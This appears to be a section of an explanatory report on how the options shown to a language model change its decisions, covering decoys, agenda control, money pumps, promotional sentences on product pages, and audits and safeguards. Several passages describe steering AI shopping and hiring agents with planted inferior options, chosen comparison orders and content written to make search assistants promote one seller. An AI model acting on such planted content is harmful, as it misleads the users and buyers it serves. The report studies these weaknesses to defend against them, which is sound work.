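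A decoy has the same effect whether it is accidental or planted, because the model receives the same prompt. But someone who wants to steer the decision can try many additions and keep one that works. PrefGraph's rate of about 3 flips per 100 menus comes from menus that nobody designed to cause flips. If each of 20 additions had an independent 3 percent chance of causing the desired flip, at least one would work 46 percent of the time. Flips cluster in close decisions, so the chances are not independent, and the 46 percent figure overstates the risk in clear cases and probably understates it in close ones.

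### Choosing the order of comparisons

Someone who can't add an option may still be able to choose which ones the model compares first. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The software has the model compare two of them, then compare the winner with the third.

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A and C | C |
| B and C | B | B and A | A |
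| A and C | C | C and B | B |

The option held back until the second round always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost. This is called agenda control, and it also works on longer lists. If X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W, someone who wants X to win can start with Z against W, then bring in Y, and then X. X wins even if it would lose to Z or W directly.

Agenda control can work even when the model's answers aren't perfectly predictable. If the model follows each of its three preferences 80 percent of the time, C wins 68 percent of the time when held back (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 16 percent when it competes in the first round. Some of this advantage comes from needing to win only one round. A model indifferent between all three would choose the held-back option half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

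The order of comparisons doesn't affect the outcome if one option beats all the others. This is always the case when the model follows a stable ranking, and it can also be the case when the losing options form a cycle. Agenda control would therefore rarely work on GPT-4o-mini in PrefGraph's office tasks, where a single ranking explained all the answers in 84 percent of combinations. It could work more often on questions like the runaway-car dilemmas, where Chawla and colleagues found cycles.

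Showing all three options at once prevents agenda control, but whatever the model picks will then be a flip.

### The money pump

Economists and philosophers use the same cycle to argue that inconsistent preferences are costly. Suppose a purchasing agent with these preferences owns A and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again but $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

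A flip would allow a shorter money pump. Suppose the agent prefers Y to X when it sees only those two, but prefers X to Y when it also sees Z, an inferior version of X. The trader hides Z and charges the agent $1 to swap X for Y, then shows Z and charges $1 to swap Y back for X. The agent loses $2 each round without ever buying Z.

The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are strong enough that it will pay the fee. Many flips occur between options that the model rates almost equally, and even a small fee might prevent those. The argument also assumes that the trades are reversible and that the trader controls which offers the agent sees.

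The agent must also judge each offer separately. If it remembered giving up A, it could refuse to pay to get A back. A model that starts a fresh conversation for each decision has no memory of past trades unless the developer supplies a record of them.

The money pump is mainly a risk for agents that trade or repeatedly revise their orders. When a model screens each job applicant once, nobody can lead it back to its starting point for a fee, even across thousands of applicants, because each decision concerns a different person. A decoy can still steer each of those decisions, because it needs only one menu to work.

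### A second, inferior application

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were usually more likely to choose a job candidate when the list also included an inferior version of that candidate. Valkanova and Yordanov conclude that applicants have an incentive to submit two CVs, a real one and an inferior fake one. If many people did this, recruiters would have to sort through more applications, with lower average qualifications.

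They infer this incentive from experiments with invented candidates and do not report any applicant who has submitted a fake second CV. Doing so would also be harder in practice than in the experiments. Applicants would have to tailor the fake CV to their main rival, and they rarely know who that is. The software would have to show the model the real and fake CVs together without recognising them as duplicates, so the fake would probably need another name. If the model scores each applicant separately, the second CV can't help.

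A recruitment agency that puts together a shortlist is in a much better position than an applicant, because it knows all the candidates and could include a real but weaker one who resembles its favourite. Sellers also have an easier task than applicants, because they can see their rivals' products and prices and can legitimately sell an inferior version of their own product.

### Changing the order or the description

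Most experiments on steering AI shoppers don't change the set of options. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, introduced ABxLab, software that edits web pages before a shopping agent reads them. They showed two product pages from a simulated shop to agents based on 17 models and told the agents to add the best product to the cart.

The main experiment used 50 pairs of similar products and ten promotional or discouraging sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!" Each sentence appeared on the first product, the second, or neither. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same material.

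The table shows the estimated effect of each feature in percentage points. In a choice between two products, an effect of 50 points means roughly a 75/25 split. The last column comes from a separate test in which both products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Favoured by the sentence | Favoured by the sentence, rating and price equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
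| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | not tested |

Some of these effects are reasonable, although Cherep and colleagues call the agents "strongly biased choosers". An agent that knows nothing else about the user's wishes has good reason to pick the product with the higher rating or the lower price. A recommendation from a respected reviewer is also useful if it is true. Choosing by order is harder to defend, and GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first product about 94 percent of the time.

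The added sentences influenced GPT-5 far more when rating and price could no longer decide the choice, which fits the earlier finding that near-ties are the easiest choices to change. The sentences had almost no effect when the user was described as distrusting expert recommendations.

Cherep and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 20 sets of three products. They did not compare the results with choices between two products from the same sets, so this test can't show whether the third product changed the choice between the other two.

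Sellers can use AI to tailor their product descriptions to AI buyers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this with an AI agent that rewrote descriptions. Most rewrites had a negligible effect, but in 25 percent of cases a single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

### What a sentence is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how large a price increase a sentence added to one product can offset. The choice rate alone doesn't show how strong the sentence's effect is once models choose that product nearly every time. The researchers showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 percent. The "price-equivalent" is the premium at which the model chooses the product only half the time.

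The main audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials. It used twelve product pairs, six of headphones and six of coffee machines, and the researchers balanced both the order of the products and which one had the sentence. They ran the same test on Jev separately. The table shows price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the original price.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
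|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.4 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.3 |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

For GPT-4o, the claim about 10,000 customers offset a premium of about $17 on a $130 product. A neutral factual sentence was almost as effective when prices were equal, but it offset a premium of only 2 percent. The last row shows the clearest case of steering by description alone, because both products have the same return rate.

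A price-equivalent depends on how much the model cares about price as well as on how persuasive the sentence is. In a simple version of the calculation, the log-odds of choosing the promoted product are

$$L(g) = a - bg,$$

where g is the price premium, a is the pull of the sentence at equal prices and b is the model's sensitivity to price. The log-odds reach zero at g = a/b, so a model that barely reacts to price can produce a large figure even for a weak sentence. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some promoted products at more than twice the price. But even without a promotional sentence, it chose the dearer of two identical products 44 percent of the time at a premium of 10 percent.

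A platform can also steer a model's choice by changing the order of the options. Buecheler and colleagues estimate that being listed first offset a price premium of at most 3.2 percent for the price-sensitive models, 14 percent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent for two models that largely ignored price. Jev picked the first product in 60 percent of trials, although position had almost no average effect on its probabilities in Rajput and colleagues' classification tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the products were so closely matched that even a small preference for the first position could decide the answer.

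Every menu in this study had two products, so the study did not measure how large a price cut would offset a decoy's effect. A tester could use the same method to find out, by adding a decoy and then lowering the rival's price until the target's share returned to its original level.

### Changing the words around the menu

Whoever writes the menu may be able to steer the choice without changing the options. In the product choices from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, only a sentence before the question changed. It suggested buying either for pleasure or for practical use. On average, the 12 models chose the more expensive version more than twice as often when the sentence suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use.

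The size of the effect depended on the sentence. Describing the purchase as a small treat instead of an ordinary purchase made the expensive version about three and a half times as likely to be chosen. Saying the buyer was paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised its share by 36 percent, even though the buyer could keep any unspent balance in both cases. Another pair of sentences described the shop's own page as either a curated selection with staff picks or a comparison page sorted by price, a change that a platform could easily make itself.

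In another part of the study, seven smaller models read eight example purchases before a neutrally worded question. When all eight examples suggested pleasure instead of practical use, the expensive version's average share rose from 49 to 74 percent, a shift of about 1.1 in log-odds. For comparison, Jev's log-odds typically moved by 0.20 to 0.23 when Rajput and colleagues added one unrelated label, and by about 1 when they lengthened the menu from two options to 255. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and because 1.1 is the change in an average share, while Jev's figures are typical sizes of individual shifts.

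The larger effect of wording is not necessarily a larger fault, because wording can tell a model what the user wants. If a user calls something an ordinary purchase, a model can reasonably infer that they don't want to pay for luxury. An inferior product on the list gives no such information. Reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect of wording either, and it significantly increased the effect in two of the four models tested with reasoning on and off.

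### When an AI writes the menu for a person

An AI assistant can also steer a person by choosing the shortlist. In a theoretical model by Guo and colleagues, buyers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more in a comparison. A buyer in this model can end up worse off even when the assistant ranks the products correctly and includes the best one.

In an invented example, a buyer would see only A and C without the assistant but sees A and B with it, and competition has made A slightly cheaper.

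| Product | Value to the buyer | Price without the assistant | Price with the assistant | Real gain with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $62 | $60 | $40 |
| B | $80 | not shown | $45 | $35 |
| C | $40 | $32 | not shown | – |

Compared with C, A is 2.5 times as valuable but only 1.9 times as expensive. Quality stands out, so the buyer chooses A and gains $38. Compared with B, A is 25 percent more valuable but 33 percent more expensive, so price stands out. If the buyer then discounts quality by 30 percent, A seems to offer a gain of $10 and B $11, so the buyer switches to B. The actual gain is $35, $3 less than before, even though A is still available at a lower price.

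This is a mistake relative to what the buyer values, but it is not a flip, because a ranking of B, A, C would explain both choices. The market model shows that an accurate assistant could cause such losses, but it is not evidence that existing assistants do. In some versions of the market, buyers gain as a group even though some individuals lose.

### Evidence from live systems

Evidence from systems in use is stronger for steering decisions through the wording of options than through the set of options shown. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially written page content made production search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors. When more sellers did this, recommendation rates fell for everyone. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 report that retailers already edit their websites to become more visible in AI recommendations.

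The best field evidence on decoys concerns people. Devine and colleagues analysed 3.6 million wine purchases in British grocery shops and found that inferior options made buyers more likely to choose the wines these decoys were meant to promote. But the change in preference was only about 1 percent, much smaller than in many laboratory experiments. There appears to be no comparable study of a live system in which a language model makes the choice.

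Simulated markets don't fill this gap if they assume that decoys work. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) includes decoys among four ways to exploit AI shoppers. It relies on Itzhak and colleagues for evidence that models respond to decoys, and cites shifts of 20 to 30 percent in experiments on people. The paper calls its estimates of the harm a conservative lower bound because it leaves out other biases. The total harm may be higher than estimated, but the wine data suggest that the decoy effects the paper assumes could be too large for real shops.

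It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that someone could steer a live system's decision just by changing which options it sees. Laboratory tests show that adding a well-chosen inferior option, or decoy, can change a close decision when the model sees two or three candidates with two qualifications each. Real menus are often longer and their options differ in many more ways, which probably makes decoys harder to design and less effective. The risk is greatest at the end of a selection process, when a few close rivals remain and one party decides who else is on the list.

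A shopping platform could test this by randomly including an inferior third product when its AI agent compares the same two leading products, keeping the order and descriptions of those two the same. If the agent's choice between the two changed when the third was present, that would be field evidence that adding an option can steer the decision.

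## What should be changed or checked before a model decides?

If a model returns a probability for every option, a developer can prevent flips without changing the model. The model sees the same complete list for every case, and the software takes the highest-scoring action that the company's rules permit. Suppose a shop does not refund purchases after 30 days. The model still scores "refund" for a late return, but the software skips it and takes the next permitted action. Each case has only one ranking, so ruling out a refund can't change the choice between "replace" and "escalate".

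Li and Chen use the same calculation to forecast accuracy, and their figures suggest that filtering does not systematically make a model less accurate. They compared filtering the complete list with making a fresh request that showed only the shorter menu. When that menu held the model's own two highest-rated labels, filtering was more accurate for three of seven decision models and less accurate for the other four, with differences of 0.4 to 9.8 percentage points. Li and Chen did not test filtering as a safeguard against flips, so its use for that purpose is an inference.

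Filtering works only while the complete list stays the same. If the shop adds "store credit", every case has a new prompt and possibly a new ranking. If the model writes only one answer, the software has no second choice to use when that answer isn't permitted. An option that the software will skip can still influence the scores of the others, although its influence is the same whether or not it is permitted.

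### Asking about each option separately

Rajput and colleagues tried a different remedy on Jev. They asked a separate yes/no question about each option, all in the same call, rather than one question listing all the options. They then took the option with the highest probability of "yes".

This made the scores almost independent of the menu. Lengthening the list to as many as 128 options typically changed the log ratio of two options' scores by at most 0.02, whereas adding a single option had changed Jev's log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52 when it chose from a list.

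But the yes/no method picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 options, it was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent for the ordinary question. Rajput and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 2 points, so it failed their test. Ties between options do not explain the loss, because they occurred in only 4 percent of calls and the method still trailed by about 7 points when the researchers counted every tie as correct.

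A likely reason is that several labels can fit the same message. If a customer asks where a new card is, "yes" is a reasonable answer for both "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". When one question lists both labels, the model has to compare them.

Rajput and colleagues therefore recommend the ordinary question for picking an answer and yes/no questions for scores that a company wants to compare across menus. A routing system could use the ordinary question to choose the department and a yes/no score to decide whether to act automatically. The researchers also suggest using the yes/no scores to break near-ties, but they have not tested this.

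### Warning the model

A developer could also tell the model about decoys. Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning to their recruitment prompt, explaining the attraction effect, giving an example of a biased hiring decision and advising the model on how to avoid one.

The warning did not significantly reduce the effect in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it for other occupations. Four descriptions of the recruiter's role, some with instructions to be unbiased, made no significant difference either.

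With only six occupations, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. Newer models may also follow such warnings better. But the warning helped with some jobs and hurt with others, so a company can't rely on it without testing it on its own cases.

### Voting over several orders

Asking the same question with the options in several orders and taking the most common answer requires several runs per question and can improve accuracy only slightly. Song and colleagues tried this with the eight option orders of their exam questions. Voting raised the accuracy of both versions of Jev by about 1 point over their average accuracy with a single order. The gains for the six generative models ranged from 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol to 5.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

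Voting can recover a right answer only if the model gives it often enough. On more than half of the law questions where Jev changed its answer, it didn't give the right one in any order. For Jev, voting over eight different orders was also not measurably more accurate than voting over eight repeats in the same order.

Getting the same answer in every order does not reliably show that the answer is correct. Jev chose the same option in all eight orders on 58 to 59 percent of the exam questions, and 37 to 38 percent of those answers were wrong. On an easier set of 300 questions, 8 to 9 percent of its unanimous answers were wrong. How much a company can trust agreement across orders therefore depends heavily on how hard its cases are.

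Averaging the probabilities has a clearer benefit. Li and Chen found that averaging over two orders cut the calibration error of their decision models from 0.09 to 0.03. Going from one order to 16 raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Averaging over two orders is therefore worthwhile if the software applies a threshold to the probability, but further orders add little.

Voting or averaging across different orders of the options does not remove menu-dependence, because every order contains the same options. GPT-4 still showed the attraction effect after Valkanova and Yordanov combined its answers from all six orders. The shifts in Jev's odds also remained after Rajput and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two main labels. Averaging over random subsets of the options would address menu-dependence more directly, but Rajput and colleagues, who propose it, have not tried it.

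### Training for consistency

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes that developers measure a model's contradictions and train it to have fewer. The developer generates artificial problems, collects the model's answers and calculates a penalty based on how badly they conflict, so nobody has to supply the right answers.

Suppose a model assigns a 60 percent chance to rain tomorrow and a 50 percent chance to no rain. A trader could charge the model $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. The guaranteed profit is $0.10 on two $1 bets, a penalty of 0.05 per dollar staked. The penalty is zero only when the model's probabilities are coherent.

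Andrews describes two similar penalties for choices. One is for choices made under a budget and equals 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index, on which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997. The other is for choices among investments whose payoffs depend on circumstances, and it is zero only if one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain all the choices. All three penalties usually shrink gradually as the contradictions do, which makes them more useful for training than a pass-or-fail test.

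*Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and includes no training run, so it has no results of its own. Andrews cites encouraging work by Kim and colleagues, who reduced one kind of inconsistency in models' predictions by training them on a measure of self-consistency, and by Chandak and colleagues, who found that training a model to forecast outcomes made its forecasts less contradictory. But these experiments concerned stated probabilities, not choices between actions such as "hold" and "phone screen".

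None of the three penalties applies directly to a menu of separate actions. A developer might instead penalise any change in the odds between two actions when a third is added. That would push the model towards Luce's rule, under which adding a reworded copy of one action makes the model less likely to choose the others. Penalising only violations of regularity would not push the model towards Luce's rule, because elimination by aspects also satisfies regularity.

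Even that penalty could punish a reasonable change, such as the diner's switch to steak after seeing snails on the menu. Drawing the training menus at random, and telling the model so, should reduce this problem because the added options would then carry no information. The developer would still need a separate source of correct answers, because a model that always ranks the actions in the same wrong order would receive no penalty.

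Buchanan and Foster did train a model, but towards a chosen attitude to risk instead of general consistency. They describe the value of a portfolio as

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Take one portfolio with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another with 12 and 20 percent. Written as decimals, their values are 0.05 − 0.0125β and 0.12 − 0.0544β. These are equal when β is about 1.67, so a model with a higher β should pick the safer portfolio and one with a lower β the riskier one.

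Buchanan and Foster set target values for β and report that the trained model's choices matched them with high precision. This is good evidence that a company can give a model a particular risk attitude, but it doesn't show that the training reduces menu-dependence, because they estimate β from menus of two. A model could match the target on every pair and still change its odds between the two portfolios when a useless third one appears. A company that trains a model this way should repeat the third-portfolio test afterwards.

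### Shortening the menu

Li and Chen also raised accuracy by shortening the menu. They gave kev-0.8B, a small decision model, 500 user requests to classify. It was right 69.0 percent of the time when it chose from all 150 labels and 95.4 percent from a curated menu of five. A model five times the size reached only 80.0 percent on the full list.

The short menus must have been designed to include the right label. In the same experiment, random menus of 15 labels gave an accuracy of 86.4 percent. Completely random menus would have included the right label only 10 percent of the time, so accuracy could not have exceeded 10 percent. The formula Li and Chen use to explain the result also assumes that every request the model got right on the full list stays right on the short one, which requires the right label to be there.

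The menu of five was even easier, because its wrong labels were ones the model had already rated as unlikely. A live system could not build such a menu without knowing the answer. A search step that picks the options tends to return the labels that are easiest to confuse, and this can lower accuracy, as it did when kev-0.8B chose from its own 15 highest-rated labels.

If the search can miss the right answer, accuracy is approximately

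$$\text{accuracy} = r \times a,$$

where r is the share of menus that contain the right answer and a is the model's accuracy on those menus. The short menu is better only if r is greater than the accuracy on the full list divided by a. For the menu of five, that is 69.0/95.4, so the search would have to include the right label at least 72 percent of the time. It would have to do better than that on menus with closer rivals, because a would be lower.

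Li and Chen also tested menus that could leave out the right label. The table shows kev-0.8B's results with 15 random labels. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Right label on the menu (percent) | Accuracy when it is there (percent) | Overall accuracy, short menu (percent) | Accuracy, full list (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 55 | 44 | 24 | 37 |
| HWU64 | 21 | 70 | 15 | 62 |
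| MASSIVE | 27 | 82 | 22 | 63–64 |

Li and Chen call all three of these menus "deployable", meaning only that the short menu would beat the full list if the search were good enough. At the rates they measured, none of the twelve combinations they report beat the full list.

Merging labels that mean nearly the same thing is a safer way to simplify a menu. Li and Chen tested this on 2,000 requests. When the software merged the labels after the model had answered, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 71.4 percent. When the model chose again from the merged list, accuracy was only 67.2 percent. Some of the gain is automatic, because confusing two merged labels no longer counts as an error. Merging labels at random also raised accuracy, to 68.1 percent. Merging makes sense only when the company would take the same action for both labels.

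### Forecasting the effect of a new menu

Saved probabilities can help a team decide which shorter menus to test. The team runs its test cases once on the complete list and saves the probability the model gives each option. For each shorter menu, the team predicts that the model will choose the most probable remaining option, then compares these predictions with the right answers to estimate accuracy.

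Li and Chen say that the method needs no labelled answers, which is true for predicting choices but not for calculating how accurate those choices are. The team can still save work by reusing one set of right answers and one run of the model for every menu. When Li and Chen used the method to compare ten ways of building a menu, it correctly identified the best one, with a forecast of 96.6 percent against a measured 95.4 percent.

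The reliability of a forecast depends on the model. Forecasts were almost exact for Open-Jev-2B when the only change to the full list was that some labels were removed. They were less reliable for most of the other decision models on menus with many close rivals, and were off by 14.2 points when kev-0.8B chose from its own three highest-rated labels. They could also be far off for generative models. Jev was not tested, and its odds change with the menu, so forecasts of its individual choices are likely to be wrong when options are nearly tied.

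The method also can't predict the effect of a new action, because the saved results contain no score for that action. A team can use the method to discard poor menus with little compute, but should run the model on the menu it picks.

### An audit a team can run

The published flip rates come from other companies' models, cases and menus, so a team needs to measure its own rates. Suppose a shop uses a model to handle returns, and the model can choose "refund", "replace" or "escalate", with "refund" removed after 30 days. The shop is considering adding "store credit". "Refund" and "store credit" can each be present or absent, so four menus can occur in use, and the audit needs to cover only those.

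The team might pick 100 real cases, of which 50 are near-ties. To find near-ties, it can run the model once on a larger sample and select cases where two actions both have substantial probability. If the model returns only text, the team can run each case several times and select those with mixed answers. It should leave these runs out of the results, because some cases will have looked close by chance.

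Each menu has to appear in a balanced set of orders. Menus of two or three actions have few enough orders to use them all. A menu of four has 24, but eight are enough to put every action in each position equally often and ahead of each other action equally often. The team can get these eight by starting with one order, moving the first action to the end three times to make three more, and then reversing all four. The team also runs everything twice to measure noise.

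| Menu | Orders | Calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| replace, escalate | 2 | 4 |
| refund, replace, escalate | 6 | 12 |
| replace, escalate, store credit | 6 | 12 |
| refund, replace, escalate, store credit | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 44 |

For 100 cases, that is 4,400 calls. Rajput and colleagues paid $6.79 for 284,463 calls to Jev with short texts, so an audit of this size would cost about 10 cents at the same price. Larger generative models and longer cases would cost more, but the main expense will usually be the time people spend working out the right actions.

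For each case and menu, the team averages the probabilities over the orders and records the top action. It then compares how often the top action flips between menus with how often it changes between two runs of the same menu. If 6 percent of cases flip but 5 percent change on a rerun, the menu probably matters little. The team should also measure the shifts in log-odds, with the squared-excess correction for noise, because a shift can cross a threshold without changing the top action. A separate run in the live system's order will show the combined effect of menu and position.

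Two runs are not enough to measure log-odds when the model returns only text. Reliably detecting the earlier change from 60/40 to 30/50/20 takes about 90 answers per menu. Rounding up to 96 splits the answers evenly among the option orders. With four menus, that makes 384 calls per case, or 3,840 for ten near-ties. Testing many pairs of menus will produce some false alarms, so the team should repeat any apparent effect with new calls.

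The results for near-ties and ordinary cases should be kept separate, because near-ties make up half of the audit but perhaps a tenth of real returns. If 24 percent of near-ties and 2 percent of other cases flip, the rate in live use is about 4.2 percent (0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 2), compared with 13 percent in the audit.

### How many flips are acceptable?

The tolerance for flips should depend on how much harm a wrong action would do. A flip between "replace" and "escalate" may waste ten minutes of an employee's time, while a wrong refund may lose the company the price of the product.

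Suppose a wrong action costs $40, a human review costs $3, and each case has one right action. When the model's choice flips between two menus, at least one of its two answers is wrong. If the menus are equally common, the model will act wrongly in at least half of the cases that flip. That is 12 percent of near-ties and 1 percent of other cases, for an expected loss of $4.80 per near-tie and $0.40 per other case. Reviewing near-ties is therefore worthwhile if the reviewer usually gets them right. Menu-dependence alone would not justify reviewing the other cases, although other errors might.

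A strict tolerance needs a larger audit. If none of 100 randomly chosen cases flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 cases without a flip, which means 13,200 calls with the four menus above.

### Rules for daily use

Some of the rules that follow from this have direct experimental support, and others are inferences.

| Rule | Basis |
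|---|---|
| Record the menu, its order, the wording and the model version with every decision | Inference: nobody can identify a flip later without them |
| Set probability thresholds separately for each menu | Evidence from Jev, whose odds shift with the menu; even under Luce's rule, probabilities change when an option is added |
| Retest when an action is added | Evidence from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Jev |
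| Retest when an action or the question is reworded | Evidence from several decision models |
| Merge actions that mean the same thing | Evidence from tests with paraphrases and merged labels |
| Send near-ties to a person or a fixed rule | Mostly inference, with indirect evidence |

Rewording the question can matter as much as changing the menu. When Li and Chen changed only the question above a fixed menu of 15 labels, Open-Jev-2B's accuracy ranged from 45.4 to 71.4 percent. An edit that looks cosmetic to a developer can therefore invalidate an earlier audit.

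One reason for the rule about near-ties is that an added option changed Jev's top choice two to three times as often in contested bank messages as in bank messages overall. There is also evidence that passing uncertain cases to a better judge is worth the cost. When Li and Chen passed the 10 percent of requests on which kev-0.8B was least confident to a larger model, accuracy rose from 64.4 to 71.2 percent, at one and a half times the original cost. Running the small model twice and averaging the results cost more and raised accuracy to only 65.2 percent.

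The experiment used a larger model only as a stand-in for a human reviewer, and it measured accuracy rather than how often choices flipped. For another family of models, handing off the least confident cases did not always work better than handing off random ones, so a team should check that the cases it sends to people are the ones the model gets wrong.

Settling near-ties with a fixed rule costs less than having a person do it. The shop could rank its actions by how easily it can reverse them and take whichever of the two leading actions ranks higher. The ranking never changes, so the rule itself can't cause a flip. But a case may be a near-tie on one menu and a clear decision on another, so the menu could still affect whether the rule applies. Scoring every case on the same complete list of actions also avoids this problem.
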